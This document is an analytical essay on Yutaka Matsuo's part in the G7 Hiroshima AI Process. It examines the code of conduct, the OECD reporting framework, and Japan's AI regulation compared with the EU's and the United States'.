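# Yutaka Matsuo on the G7 Hiroshima AI Process and international AI governance

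## The Hiroshima AI Process and Matsuo's part in it

The Hiroshima AI Process is a series of international talks on generative AI (software that produces text, images or sound on request) and other advanced AI. The Group of Seven (G7) launched the talks in May 2023, during Japan's presidency of the group. The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union takes part in its meetings. By the end of 2023 the talks had produced guiding principles and a code of conduct. Both are soft law, meaning that governments urge organisations to follow them but there is no penalty for not doing so.

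Yutaka Matsuo, an AI researcher and professor of engineering at the University of Tokyo, became chair of the Japanese government's AI Strategy Council (AI戦略会議), a panel of outside experts, in the same month. Matsuo's slides of April 2025, *AIの最新動向とエコシステムの展開* ("Latest trends in AI and the development of an ecosystem"), list three other relevant posts. Matsuo has been president of the Japan Deep Learning Association, which promotes deep learning in Japanese industry, since 2017, and an outside director of the investment company SoftBank Group since 2019. In 2024 Matsuo also became chair of the government's AI institutional study group, which considered what legal framework Japan needed for AI. The SoftBank seat is a tie to the industry that the code of conduct addresses. According to the same slides, SoftBank Group and OpenAI agreed in February 2025 to form a joint venture, and Google became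 a partner of Matsuo's laboratory in June 2024. These ties are relevant to Matsuo's opinions on how firmly governments should handle developers, though they don't make any given opinion wrong.

### How the G7 reached its texts

On 30 April 2023, three weeks before the Hiroshima summit, the G7's digital and technology ministers agreed to create a forum on generative AI. *広島ＡＩプロセスについて* (2023), by the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, lists the forum's topics as governance, intellectual property, transparency, disinformation and responsible use. In their communiqué of 20 May, the G7 leaders told ministers to set up the Hiroshima AI Process before the end of the year, through a G7 working group, and to cooperate with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI).

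The working group first met on 30 May. Japan, as chair, sent every member a questionnaire about national views on generative AI, and had to draft its own answers too. On 7 September the ministers met and agreed that the process would produce international guidelines for everyone involved with AI and a code of conduct for developers. In October Japan presented the work at the Internet Governance Forum, a United Nations meeting in Kyoto, where governments from outside the G7, companies and academics could comment.

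In a statement on 30 October, the G7 leaders (2023) welcomed the finished guiding principles and code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI, and called on those organisations to commit to the code. They also gave ministers until the end of the year to produce a Comprehensive Policy Framework and a work plan. Asia News Network reported in *G7 agrees on AI-related guidelines at ministerial meeting* (2023) that the ministers agreed on both at an online meeting on 1 December, which Junji Suzuki, then Japan's internal affairs minister, joined from Tokyo. The leaders endorsed the framework on 6 December.

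The guiding principles describe responsible conduct in general terms, and the code of conduct turns them into a longer list of actions for developers. The Comprehensive Policy Framework is the December package that contains both, along with joint projects. In it, the ministers extended the principles from developers to all AI actors, including users. The work plan covers what the G7 would do after Japan's presidency. Habuka and Socol de la Osa, in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, call the framework the first policy package of its kind from the G7's leaders, and the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Hiroshima AI Process* makes a similar claim. Two later additions recur in the debate. The reporting framework is a questionnaire, run by the OECD since 2025, through which organisations publish how they apply the code. The Friends Group consists of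 countries and regions, most of them outside the G7, that support the aims of the process.

Governments negotiated the Hiroshima AI Process. The internal affairs and foreign ministries led for Japan, and an AI Strategy Team of officials under Hideki Murai, an adviser to Prime Minister Fumio Kishida, coordinated the rest of the government. According to the AI Strategy Team's minutes of its ninth meeting (2023), officials from the Cabinet Office, the Digital Agency and the internal affairs, foreign, education and industry ministries, among others, met on 12 July to hear a report on the second G7 working group and discuss Japan's stance in the talks. Yutaka Matsuo (松尾豊) is not on the attendance list; the Matsuo listed is 松尾泰樹, a senior Cabinet Office official.

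### What the AI Strategy Council contributed

Some accounts give the council a much larger role. In April 2024 the Japan Economic Foundation held a roundtable with Matsuo and two others, which its magazine *Japan SPOTLIGHT* printed. The moderator, the foundation's chairman Masakazu Toyoda, introduced Matsuo as chairman of the council "which compiled the Hiroshima AI Process", but later in the conversation he said the Japanese government had compiled it. Chizuru Suga, an industry ministry official who also took part, credited Kishida with proposing the process and the internal affairs ministry with earning the trust that let Japan chair the talks.

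The AI Strategy Council had eight members, including a lawyer, the head of a cloud computing company and the head of a firm in the manga business. It first met on 11 May 2023, eleven days after the G7 ministers had chosen their topics. According to the minutes, Kishida closed the meeting by saying that the council's work should feed into government strategy and international rule-making. Fifteen days later the council produced its *AI に関する暫定的な論点整理* (2023), or "Provisional Summary of Issues on AI". Most of it deals with domestic matters: seven kinds of risk, from leaks of confidential information to unemployment, then the use of AI, then computing power and data.

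The chapter on basic principles opens with about a page on international rules. The council's members argued that no single country or region can deal with AI's risks alone, because AI has no borders, spreads easily and can affect the whole world. In their view, countries therefore need to keep their rules consistent with the broad ideas they share, and to secure interoperability while checking where the details differ. Interoperability here means that national systems of rules can work alongside one another without becoming identical. The members wanted the government to contribute, with help from experts, at the OECD, the G7, GPAI and the standards body ISO. They called the Hiroshima AI Process a big step for international coordination and wrote that Japan must go on leading the discussion. They added that the council would contribute too.

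The members also gave reasons to listen to Japan. They said its long experience of disasters might let it lead on AI for disaster relief and on what to do when a widely used AI system goes down. They conceded that few large generative models had come from Japan, but judged its technical level roughly equal to that of other countries, apart from the United States and China. They also thought Japanese researchers, whom they described as fair, neutral and highly ethical, were well placed to help where interests clash. This last point is closer to national self-praise than to argument, since they gave no evidence for it.

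The papers for the council's meeting of 26 May 2023 included a provisional English translation of the digest, and four days later Japan put a digest before the first G7 working group. According to the minutes of the council's meeting on 26 June, the internal affairs minister, Takeaki Matsumoto, told members that the government had done this to give the G7 a foundation for its discussions. The council also discussed Japan's draft answers to the questionnaire at that meeting.

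The council's most direct influence probably came in August. The minutes of 4 August 2023 list an unpublished paper sketching the interim results of the process. Members commented on it, and Murai said the government would use their comments to write a Japanese proposal for the September meeting. In the minutes of 8 September 2023, Murai reported that the G7 had agreed on the outline of the guidelines for developers, based on Japan's proposal. The secretariat withheld the August comments, so outsiders cannot trace any line of the October texts to the council, let alone its chair.

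There are also reasons to think the council's role was small. The ministers had fixed the five topics before the council existed, and their April declaration had already stressed interoperability, the main idea of the summary's international page. In August one member was still asking for research into what the term meant in the Hiroshima AI Process. The council held no formal meeting between 8 September and 7 November, when the outline was turned into finished text, although Murai had promised in August to seek members' views informally during the negotiations.

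The two lead ministries reported the result at the meeting of 7 November 2023, a week after the leaders had welcomed the guiding principles. One member remarked that the principles hardly touched on disinformation. Sanae Takaichi, the minister for science and technology policy, thanked the ministries for their efforts in producing the documents. Murai, by then deputy chief cabinet secretary, thanked the council for the summary of issues from which the work had started and for its discussion of Japan's negotiating stance. According to the minutes of 21 December 2023, Prime Minister Kishida said that the council had given the process its "compass" (羅針盤).

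Politicians are bound to be generous when they thank a panel they appointed. Murai's two specific items deserve more weight than Kishida's comparison of the summary to a compass, and the earlier minutes support both items. The G7 ministers had already taken the direction the summary set out. The word "compiled" is also too strong.

Matsuo's account is more careful than Toyoda's introduction. In his slides for the council's ninth meeting, in 2024, *生成AIの産業における可能性* ("The potential of generative AI in industry"), Matsuo wrote that the council had been at the centre of Japan's AI policy over the past year, and that the policy had moved as fast as other countries'. He was referring to Japanese AI policy as a whole, and listed the Hiroshima AI Process as one item in it, under Japan's leadership of the global debate, without calling it the council's work.

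### Which words are Matsuo's

The published minutes are summaries that give ministers' remarks under their names but list the members' main opinions as bullet points without names. For the international talks, even this list is often missing. The June minutes record only that members discussed the next steps, and the August minutes omit the comments as confidential.

A remark with no named speaker cannot count as Matsuo's, however well it might fit. At the first meeting, one member wanted soft law wherever possible, on the premise of international coordination. Another thought the choice between binding law and soft law unproductive, and argued that sensible binding rules need not hold back innovation and can make business more predictable. Attributing the first remark to Matsuo would make him look like a convinced opponent of regulation, and attributing the second would suggest nearly the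 opposite. He may have made one of these remarks or neither, and the subject of a remark or its place in the bullet points is not enough to identify the speaker.

The minutes attribute a few remarks to Matsuo as chair. On 11 May he explained that the aim was to sort the issues and so define the scope of later discussion. On 21 December he set out the agenda and presented the council's tasks for the coming year, while the internal affairs minister reported on the Hiroshima AI Process. Matsuo's remarks were procedural and did not include a view on what the G7 should have agreed.

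According to the minutes of 26 May 2023, officials presented a draft of the summary of issues based on members' views. The members then stayed on by themselves, in a session scheduled for two hours, to argue over the wording and agree on a final version. Matsuo is named on it as chair. It is fair to say that he accepted the text, including its page on international rules, but not to quote a sentence from it as his own, because eight people and a team of officials worked on it.

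The remaining sources carry Matsuo's name. Six of the eight members, including Matsuo, submitted their own papers on 26 May; Matsuo's is a short slide that touches on international coordination. Matsuo's later slide decks compress a policy judgement into half a line. Published conversations, such as the *Japan SPOTLIGHT* roundtable, attribute each answer to its speaker. In that roundtable, Matsuo compares Japan's approach with those of the European Union and the United States.

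## Matsuo on the guiding principles and the code of conduct

Matsuo's clearest public remarks on the Hiroshima texts appeared in early 2024 in *KIZUNA*, an English-language magazine of the Government of Japan. He said that international consensus takes priority in the wording, but that it is also very important to be as specific as possible. He therefore called it a "great achievement" that the code of conduct contained "a certain level of specificity". The magazine also reports that he thought it very important to have a common framework only seven months after the talks began. "Speed is of the essence", he said, because the technology advances so quickly.

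As chair of a government council, Matsuo was unlikely to criticise one of the government's successes in its own magazine, so his praise is weak evidence by itself. But readers can check both remarks against the code and against what companies and governments have done with it since.

### What the texts ask for

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* offers "voluntary guidance" to organisations that build the most advanced AI. It calls on them to take eleven actions, in proportion to the risks:

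1. Identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout development, including before release.
2. Find and fix vulnerabilities and patterns of misuse after release.
3. Publish what systems can and cannot do, and what people should and should not use them for.
4. Share information and report incidents to other developers, governments, civil society and academics.
5. Adopt and disclose policies on governance and risk management.
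6. Invest in security, including protection against hackers and insiders.
7. Develop and use ways for people to recognise AI-generated content, where technically feasible.
8. Prioritise research that reduces risks to society, safety and security.
9. Prioritise AI systems that address problems such as climate change, health and education.
10. Help to develop international technical standards, and adopt them where appropriate.
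11. Manage the quality of data, and protect personal data and intellectual property.

The guiding principles cover the same eleven points. In December 2023, the ministers extended the principles to all AI actors and added a twelfth. According to the summary by two Japanese officials, Teramura and Iida (2025), in *Hiroshima AI Process and Reporting Framework*, the twelfth principle encourages everyone involved with AI to share information about new risks and to improve their own digital literacy and, where appropriate, other people's, including their understanding of how AI can worsen the spread of disinformation. The other eleven apply to all AI actors only as far as appropriate, and parts of them fit only developers, according to the Japanese text of the extended principles.

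### How specific the code is

Just before it quotes Matsuo on specificity, the *KIZUNA* article gives the list of risks that developers should consider (action 1) and the technology for identifying AI-generated content (action 7) as examples of detail in the code. These examples are the best available guide to what he meant.

Under the code, developers should combine internal tests with independent external ones, using methods such as red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. They should test in secure environments at several points, especially before release, and document what they do. The code also lists risks to look for, including help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, interference with critical infrastructure, models that copy themselves or train other models, and a chain reaction that could affect an entire city.

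However, the code says testing should help to ensure that systems do not pose "unreasonable risks" without defining the phrase or giving a threshold at which a developer should hold a system back. The phrase also appears in the questionnaire for the reporting framework, which Furukawa, of the legal team at the Japanese AI company ABEJA, had to answer. According to a University of Tokyo event report, *AI ガバナンスと透明性レポートの実践に向けて* (2025), Furukawa named it as one of the terms that were hard to interpret. The code also names no body to carry out the external tests or review the results, which leaves both to the developer. Action 3 does suggest publishing the results of red-teaming, so outsiders might be able to read them.

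The code is more exact about provenance data, which records where a piece of content came from. Developers should attach this data to AI-generated content. It should identify the service or model that made the content, but need not include information about the user. Someone with the right software could check whether a given picture meets this request. Developers should also try to build tools that let users find out whether content came from their system, for example by detecting a watermark (a signal hidden in the content). But both requests apply only where "technically feasible", and the code leaves that judgement to developers. It also calls for "reliable" mechanisms without specifying how much editing a watermark must survive or how many errors a detector may make, and again nobody has the job of checking whether developers comply.

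The code also doesn't define exactly which developers it covers. It refers to "the most advanced AI systems" but gives no cut-off. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took at least 10²⁵ operations, as the news site 日本時事新聞 (2026) notes in *AI法見直しの骨子案* ("Draft outline of the AI Act review").

Matsuo's phrase is accurate if "specific" means that the code names risks and techniques. A developer can learn from it what to examine, but not when a system is too dangerous to release. *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (2024) offers some further support for his view. It proposes a list of indicators, or facts for developers to disclose, and compares it with government policies. The G7 code overlaps with 12 of the indicators, and Canada's national code with only 9. The G7 code was therefore somewhat more detailed on disclosure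 than one member's own code, even though seven governments and the EU had to accept it.

### The price of consensus and speed

According to *KIZUNA*, the texts are partly abstract so that people with different perspectives could agree on them. This explanation is the magazine's, but it fits Matsuo's priorities, which are to reach consensus first and then include as much detail as consensus allows. Moving quickly makes it harder to achieve both, because governments take longer to agree on a number than on a general description, especially if each must then defend that number at home.

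The G7 dealt with this by postponing the hard parts. In the code, it lets each jurisdiction apply the actions in its own way and asks organisations to follow them while governments work on "more enduring and/or detailed" approaches. It also promises proposals for monitoring tools. G7 ministers committed to developing these in March 2024, and according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot* (2024), the G7, under Italy's presidency, asked the OECD to design them. The OECD ran a pilot that summer and launched the reporting framework at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, according to the US think tank Brookings. That was fourteen months after the December package, twice the seven months Matsuo praised. The first large batch of company reports followed in April 2025, almost two years after the talks began.

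Publishing early could still have been right. Companies had a common list to work from while the G7 argued about monitoring, and a slower text might have been no better. One council member's comments a week after the code came out support Matsuo's worry about pace. According to the minutes of 7 November 2023, the member said that some AI features had arrived much sooner than expected. The member also said that people were connecting AI services to other tools and offering the result to others, so some were becoming providers without realising it, which blurred the line between developers, providers and users. The member wanted the rules and user education to keep up.

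A text written early also becomes outdated sooner. The G7 leaders promised in October 2023 to review and update both documents as the technology changed. In June 2026 a guide from the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, *広島AIプロセス「報告枠組み」参加に向けた手引き* (2026), still listed the original eleven actions. The update for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, was made to the reporting questionnaire instead.

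### Objections to the texts

The code is voluntary, although *KIZUNA* describes its actions as ones that developers "must abide by". In February 2024, *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* noted that companies had not signed up to the code, though they had signed up to national commitments.

Its defenders reply that companies have commercial reasons to take part. At the University of Tokyo event, Yoichi Iida, who advises the internal affairs ministry, said voluntary reporting was meant to earn companies trust and then business. A manager from the telecoms company NTT said more institutional investors had been getting in touch. But NTT was describing its own gains, and the incentive is weak for a developer whose customers don't ask about safety.

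Another reply is that the code was never meant to be sufficient on its own. In its interim summary of February 2025, the AI institutional study group, which Matsuo chaired, favoured a mix of laws and guidelines. It wanted national guidelines in line with the Hiroshima AI Process, alongside existing laws. On this view, which is the group's and not necessarily Matsuo's, the code's value depends on the laws around it.

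Unnamed members made two more specific criticisms at the council's meeting of 7 November 2023. One member found little about disinformation in the principles for developers. The member understood that the G7 planned to discuss it separately, but suggested including, for instance, support for technology to counter disinformation and the manipulation of public opinion.

The criticism applies less to the code, which lists disinformation as a risk to test for and a subject to research. In December the ministers also mentioned disinformation in the twelfth principle and planned joint projects on technical remedies. Iida and Teramura do not link these additions to the member's comment in their summary, and the leaders had already ordered the wider principles. The twelfth principle deals with disinformation mainly by raising people's awareness of it, which is a smaller step than the member had proposed.

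The other criticism concerned how to check compliance. Officials had presented ideas for making sure that businesses followed Japan's domestic AI guidelines and similar codes, including certification and external audits. A member welcomed efforts to make companies' governance visible but warned against trusting certificates too much, since companies holding Japan's privacy mark, a certificate for handling personal data, had recently had incidents. The member argued that auditors can only do so much about bias or unfairness, and that a system that keeps learning may change after the audit. A certificate could therefore give the false impression that someone had approved the AI model as a whole, and rigid checklists could add costs without making anything safer.

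This is a good argument against treating an audit as proof of safety, but a weaker one against audits in general. The member asked for effective monitoring that businesses could use, and did not argue against audits in general. The G7 ended up with something much lighter than an audit.

### The reporting framework

According to the ministry's guide, the first version of the OECD's questionnaire had 39 questions in seven sections, on subjects from risk assessment to benefits for society. Most called for written answers. The questions on testing covered how an organisation judges whether a system is fit to leave development, whether it uses numerical or qualitative measures of risk, and whether it draws on independent experts. Those on AI-generated content covered whether the organisation uses labels, watermarks or other ways of tracing content, and whether these follow international standards.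 The code does not set a measure for companies to meet, so in effect they supply their own when they answer.

On 28 May 2026 the OECD launched version 2.0, which combines multiple-choice questions with written answers. According to the OECD (2026), it is simpler for small firms and has separate questions for firms that develop models and for firms that build applications or use them.

The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* requires organisations to report every year, answer every question and attest that their answers are accurate to the best of their knowledge. OECD staff check that the organisation comes from an eligible jurisdiction, that no answer is missing and that the links work, but not whether the answers are true. The OECD may delist an organisation that gives inaccurate information or acts against its own report, but it would have to learn of this from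 someone else.

By December 2025, 24 organisations in eight countries had published reports, and Japan had supplied more of them than any other country. One more followed at the end of that month. The OECD's public list shows how the numbers had grown by 19 November 2026:

| Country | Reports in 2025 | Reports in 2026 | Organisations in either year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 9 | 8 | 11 |
| France | 0 | 10 | 10 |
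| United States | 7 | 7 | 9 |
| Canada | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Others | 7 | 6 | 9 |
| Total | 25 | 35 | 44 |

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI reported in both years. Meta and all Chinese developers are missing. The list also includes a Korean preparatory school and the Paris transport operator RATP, so growth in the number of participants does not necessarily mean that more advanced AI developers are taking part.

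Nine of the 25 organisations from 2025 had not published a second report by 19 November 2026, more than a year after their first. Five of the nine, including Amazon and SoftBank, had pledged in May to use the new version. SoftBank's only report came in April 2025 from SoftBank Corp., a subsidiary of SoftBank Group, where Matsuo sits on the board. The French model developer Mistral AI had also pledged a report but was not yet on the list.

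### What the reports reveal about compliance

A report shows what an organisation is willing to state in public about its practices. Perset and Fialho Esposito analysed the first 20 reports for the OECD in *How are AI developers managing risks?*. The OECD announced in September 2025 that many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks. The Japanese ministry's guide gives a more mixed picture of the answers to the first version. Many organisations used red-teaming or similar tests. Some used no outside body, although the code calls for independent external testing. Many used on-screen messages to tell users they were dealing with AI, but only some used tools for tracing AI-generated content. Few said they shared risk evaluation results with civil society groups.

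Readers can therefore learn from the reports about gaps that a company admits to, but they cannot tell whether the company ran the tests it describes, or ran them well. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, call the framework "voluntary, self-attested and unverified". They argue that companies should have to state which risks they face and which measures address each one, so that outsiders can judge whether companies are managing the most important risks.

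Companies also have a lot of freedom in what they write. At the University of Tokyo event, Arisa Ema, a member of the AI Strategy Council, explained that they may mark a question as not applicable or describe plans for things they have not yet done. Ema called transparency reports one necessary condition for trust, which they do not create by themselves. An employee of the telecoms company KDDI described replacing "your organization" in the questions with the company's name and having ChatGPT draft the answers for colleagues to check, since the work was largely a matter of rearranging public information. There is nothing dishonest in this, but it suggests that a report may tell outsiders little that they could not have found already. (The Japan Deep Learning Association, which Matsuo heads, co-hosted the event, but he is not among the speakers in the event report.)

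### Counting the reports in law

On 11 November 2026, the Japanese subsidiary of Anthropic, one of the reporting companies, told the working group reviewing Japan's AI Act that voluntary efforts by developers were "insufficient". According to 日本時事新聞, it supported clear rules and government oversight for developers of the most advanced models, with binding duties such as reporting serious incidents and publishing a risk report every six months. It also wanted countries to accept the same model evaluation and the same report, and proposed that reports under the Hiroshima AI Process count towards legal reporting duties.

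Anthropic would benefit because it already writes these reports and would avoid having to write others. The idea still has merit, because it would give companies a stronger reason to report and spare them from describing the same tests to several governments in different formats. There is also some evidence that compulsory disclosure changes behaviour. Saeri and colleagues cite research finding that British listed companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to European peers after the United Kingdom made them publish the figures.

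The present reports are a poor fit for a legal duty. They come once a year, which is too infrequent for the risk reports Anthropic has proposed and far too slow for reporting incidents. The OECD also states that taking part does not amount to compliance with any other framework. If Japan accepted the reports as they are, a company could meet a legal duty with answers that no official had checked. Japanese law would have to add deadlines, powers to demand evidence and consequences for false statements.

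## Japan between the European Union and the United States

Matsuo described Japan's middle position twice in early 2024, making different claims each time. He told *KIZUNA*, the Government of Japan's magazine, that Japan tends to view the development and use of AI positively but also works actively on safety. He said this puts Japan in the "middle ground" between those who promote AI and those who lean towards regulating it, but he did not name any countries.

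At the Japan Economic Foundation's roundtable on 4 April 2024, the moderator asked Matsuo to compare Japan with the EU from a developer's point of view. He replied that the EU had taken a strong regulatory position and the United States was focusing on innovation, while Japan and the United Kingdom were striking a balance. He thought Japan was "in a very good position to make its presence felt". He added that governments design AI policy partly for its political appeal, and that Japan had to think about what would really work for the economy.

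The *KIZUNA* version is hard to dispute because some people will always want more AI and others more rules, so almost any government that funds AI and publishes safety guidelines could claim the middle ground. The roundtable version is more useful because it is easier to dispute. It defines Japan's position relative to two named powers, so Japan could lose that position without changing its own rules if either power changed its approach.

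Matsuo had earlier criticised the EU's approach. In July, The Japan Times (2023) reported that Japan favoured softer rules than the EU, and quoted an unnamed official who expected the Japanese approach to be closer to the American one. In the same story, which iTnews Asia ran as *Japan leaning toward softer AI rules than EU*, Matsuo called the EU's rules a "little too strict". He said it was "almost impossible" to specify the copyrighted material used for deep learning, and that the EU cared less about promoting innovation than about making already large companies take responsibility. He made no comparable criticism of the United States in that story or at the roundtable.

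In later remarks he spoke of balance without placing Japan between the European Union and the United States. At the study group's first meeting, according to the Cabinet Office's minutes of 2 August 2024, he said that Japan had to balance responding to risks with promoting innovation. Presenting the group's draft report that December, he said Japan should avoid excessive regulation that hinders innovation but still take essential measures. According to the minutes of 26 December 2024, he ended the meeting by recalling a remark that had struck him in the group's discussion, that the proposed system was not a simple choice between hard law (binding rules) and soft law and might be the most advanced in the world.

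The roundtable version, filled out with *KIZUNA*'s description of Japan, rests on four premises:

1. The EU regulates AI strongly.
2. The United States puts innovation first.
3. Japan promotes AI while attending to safety, and so stands between them.
4. Standing between them gives Japan influence.

### The European Union and the United States since 2024

The first premise was true in April 2024 and is still largely true. EU institutions agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, and it came into force in August 2024. The study group's interim summary of February 2025 describes the Act's main parts. The Act bans AI that threatens people's safety or basic rights. Companies must assess high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, before putting them on the market. Providers of general-purpose models must prepare technical documents and disclose information about their training data. Providers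 of the largest models must also evaluate them and report incidents.

European confidence in these rules has since weakened. By the end of 2024, many in the EU worried that the rules had gone too far and stifled innovation, according to *New Government Policy Shows Japan Favors a Light Touch for AI Regulation* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a US think tank. In 2026 the EU postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, so many of its strict requirements do not yet apply.

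The second premise was weaker in April 2024 than it sounded. In an October 2023 executive order, President Biden told developers of potentially dangerous models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to keep the government informed about their work. Two months before the roundtable, Tonomura, Okada, Ikegai and colleagues (2024), a group of lawyers and academics advising Japan's ruling party, concluded in *責任あるAIの推進のための法的ガバナンスに関する素案* ("Draft on legal governance for promoting responsible AI") that the EU, the United States and China were all moving to regulate the most advanced models by law. They noted, however, that the American order bound federal agencies and did not itself set penalties for companies.

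When Matsuo said Japan was between the EU and the United States, it had less binding law on the most advanced models than either of them.

The premise became more accurate in January 2025, when President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office. Three days later he ordered a review of the measures that agencies had taken under it. But some states have added rules of their own. In September 2024 California passed one law on the transparency of AI-generated content and another on the disclosure of training data. It has since passed SB 53, which imposes duties on developers of the largest models. A company in San Francisco may therefore face more binding rules than one in Tokyo.

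At the December 2024 meeting, a member of one of Matsuo's own panels said the contrast between a hard-law EU and a soft-law United States was outdated, since both systems were still developing. According to the Cabinet Office's minutes of 2 June 2025, another member described a backlash against overregulation in Europe and confusion in the United States, where the federal government and the states were moving in different directions. That member praised Japan for keeping its approach steady. The praise is fair, but a steady approach won't by itself keep Japan midway between the EU and the United States while both are changing theirs.

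Matsuo did not explain at the roundtable what he meant by pairing Japan with the United Kingdom. The most obvious parallel is that both countries set up public institutes to study AI safety, but this does not place them between the United States and the European Union, because the United States had also set one up before Japan founded its own in February 2024.

### Midpoint or light end

In 2023 Japan had no regulations that generally constrained the use of AI, as CSIS noted in *Japan's Approach to AI Regulation and Its Impact on the 2023 G7 Presidency*. The government issued guidelines for businesses in April 2024, the month of the roundtable. The study group that Matsuo chaired considered whether Japan also needed a law.

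The group cautiously supported legislation. It wanted the state to respect businesses' initiative and to regulate by law only where it could not expect them to deal with a risk voluntarily. Its main reason was that Japanese companies take compliance so seriously that a new rule might make them hold back more than necessary from research and new services. It recommended a statute that would give the government a stronger central body for AI policy and the power to investigate how companies develop and use AI and ask them to cooperate. It wanted the statute to cover foreign companies too, because they supply much of the generative AI that people in Japan use.

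The Japanese public seems to have wanted more regulation. The group cited a KPMG survey of 17 countries in which 77% of Japanese respondents thought AI needed regulation. Only 13% thought existing rules made AI safe to use, the lowest share of any country surveyed. The draft drew 4,557 public comments. According to the minutes of 4 February 2025, about three-quarters of the comments from individuals were about subjects such as disinformation and regulation, while companies and associations asked the government not to overdo investigations and certification. Officials made some additions and told members that the substance had not changed.

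Parliament passed Japan's AI Act on 28 May 2025, and it came fully into force on 1 September. The act created a headquarters of all cabinet ministers under the prime minister, which draws up a national AI plan. 日本時事新聞 explains the two articles that matter most to companies, neither of which carries a penalty. Article 7 calls on businesses that use AI to cooperate with government policy. Under Article 16, the state gathers information, analyses cases in which AI has harmed people's rights, and gives companies guidance and advice.

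Japan's position is close to the American federal one, and far from the EU's, in what the government can compel a developer to do. The unnamed official of July 2023 predicted Japan's course well. Matsuo could reply that compulsion is the wrong measure, since Japan also has detailed guidelines, a safety institute and now a law that lets officials ask questions. That reply defends the *KIZUNA* version but does less for the roundtable version, because Matsuo was comparing binding rules there, and attention to safety does not distinguish Japan from the EU.

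At the June 2025 meeting, a member argued that a law without penalties works better because authorities with strong powers often hesitate to use them when a case is unclear. Without the threat of punishment, officials and companies could both be more open, and the government could look into grey areas early. Matsuo repeated this praise when he summed up the discussion, but as a member's opinion and not his own.

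The theory is reasonable, but it depends on companies answering. By August 2024, one member of the study group had already seen foreign companies turn to other subjects when told that Japan's guidelines carried no penalties. The member said the major companies complied anyway, but thought Japan might need legal force to obtain information. By November 2026 a government working group had found that some companies had refused to cooperate with investigations under Article 16.

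### Influence from a losing position

The best evidence for the fourth premise comes from the news story of July 2023. A softer Japanese approach could weaken the EU's attempt to make its rules a global benchmark, and the EU's industry chief, Thierry Breton, was in Tokyo that week to promote them. An undecided Japan was apparently worth persuading. (Breton had also come to discuss semiconductors, so the visit was not only about rules.)

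In a sentence that appears in the Japanese text of the roundtable but not in the English version, Matsuo said it was unusual for Japan to lead international debate in a field of cutting-edge technology, or at least to have a certain presence there. The second description is more modest and probably right. But Japan also chaired the G7 in 2023. According to Suga, the industry ministry official at the roundtable, chairing gave Japan the best view of other countries' experiments with rules. A chair also circulates the questionnaires and drafts the texts, whatever its position on regulation. Being in the middle may have made Japan more acceptable to both sides, but the events of 2023 can't show how much of its influence came from that position and how much from the chair.

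Later in the same conversation, Matsuo said that Japan was "completely behind" other countries in digital technology. People there mostly rely on foreign products such as Zoom, Word and the Mac, he said, so Japan started in AI from an uncompetitive position. He thought it was doing well in the circumstances, with many developers at work and computing power growing. But he said a losing player has no clear path to victory, because the winner uses each advantage to build the next. "The strategy of the loser" was to keep making the best moves and wait for an opportunity. In the Japanese text he compared this to a game of shogi (Japanese chess) in which Japan's score was slowly improving. A change of government in the United States might provide the opportunity.

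The figures support his pessimism. In 2023 he said that even with ten times as many GPUs, the chips used to train AI, Japan would probably still have fewer than OpenAI. The government's summary of the AI bill ranked Japan twelfth in the world for private investment in AI in 2023, at about $0.7 billion, while the United States had almost a hundred times as much.

Matsuo has since become more hopeful. In August 2024 he said that Japan had been a lap behind in developing generative AI but had begun to catch up, with some models outperforming American products in Japanese. In June 2025 he argued that Japan had a lot of room to grow because it had been slow to adopt digital technology and AI. He said AI could help with medicine, government paperwork and robots. However, slow adoption does not show that this growth will happen.

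Low use is also awkward for the economic side of his argument. The study group compared the shares of people and companies using generative AI:

| Country | Individuals | Companies, for work |
|---|---|---|
| China | 56.3% | 84.4% |
| United States | 46.3% | 84.7% |
| Germany | 34.6% | 72.7% |
| Japan | 9.1% | 46.8% |

These surveys show that light rules had not been enough to get people in Japan using AI, and regulation was probably not what held them back. The surveys came before the EU's AI Act took effect, so they can't show that strict rules do no harm.

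Matsuo's confidence in Japan's diplomacy is consistent with his gloom about its technology. Governments can listen to a country that makes few of the leading products, and may trust it more because it has less to sell. Japan's technological weakness matters when it wants something from the companies. A country that depends on foreign models and asks their makers for voluntary cooperation has little to bargain with except access to its market, and it can use that access as leverage only by making enforceable rules.

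### The 2026 plan to revise the AI Act

The government is now considering such rules. On 18 November 2026, a Cabinet Office working group circulated an outline for revising Japan's AI Act, 日本時事新聞 reported the next day. The revision would legally require providers of high-capability AI to take safety measures and report serious harm. The state could demand further reports, recommend measures and issue orders. The outline also gives the AI Safety Institute a larger role.

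The penalties would be "indirect", meaning that a company would be punished only for defying the state's requests or orders, not simply for failing to take safety measures. The group rejected regulating AI development and use as such, and saw no need to change the policy of promoting AI. It wants the new duties to apply only to AI that could be misused for cyberattacks or for terrorism with chemical, biological, nuclear or similar weapons, or that could cause serious disruption by behaving unexpectedly. Existing laws and guidelines would cover everything else.

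The rules would cover services whose AI has certain capabilities and whose use in Japan reaches a certain level. Foreign providers of such services would have the same duties as Japanese ones. A business that only builds another company's model into its own product would generally not have the same duties as the model's provider.

| | Models covered | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| EU's AI Act | General-purpose models trained with 10²⁵ operations or more, presumed to pose systemic risk | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
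| Laws in California and other states | Models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more | $1 million |
| Japan's AI Act today | No threshold | None |
| Japan's outline | High-capability AI used in Japan; no figure yet | Not yet decided |

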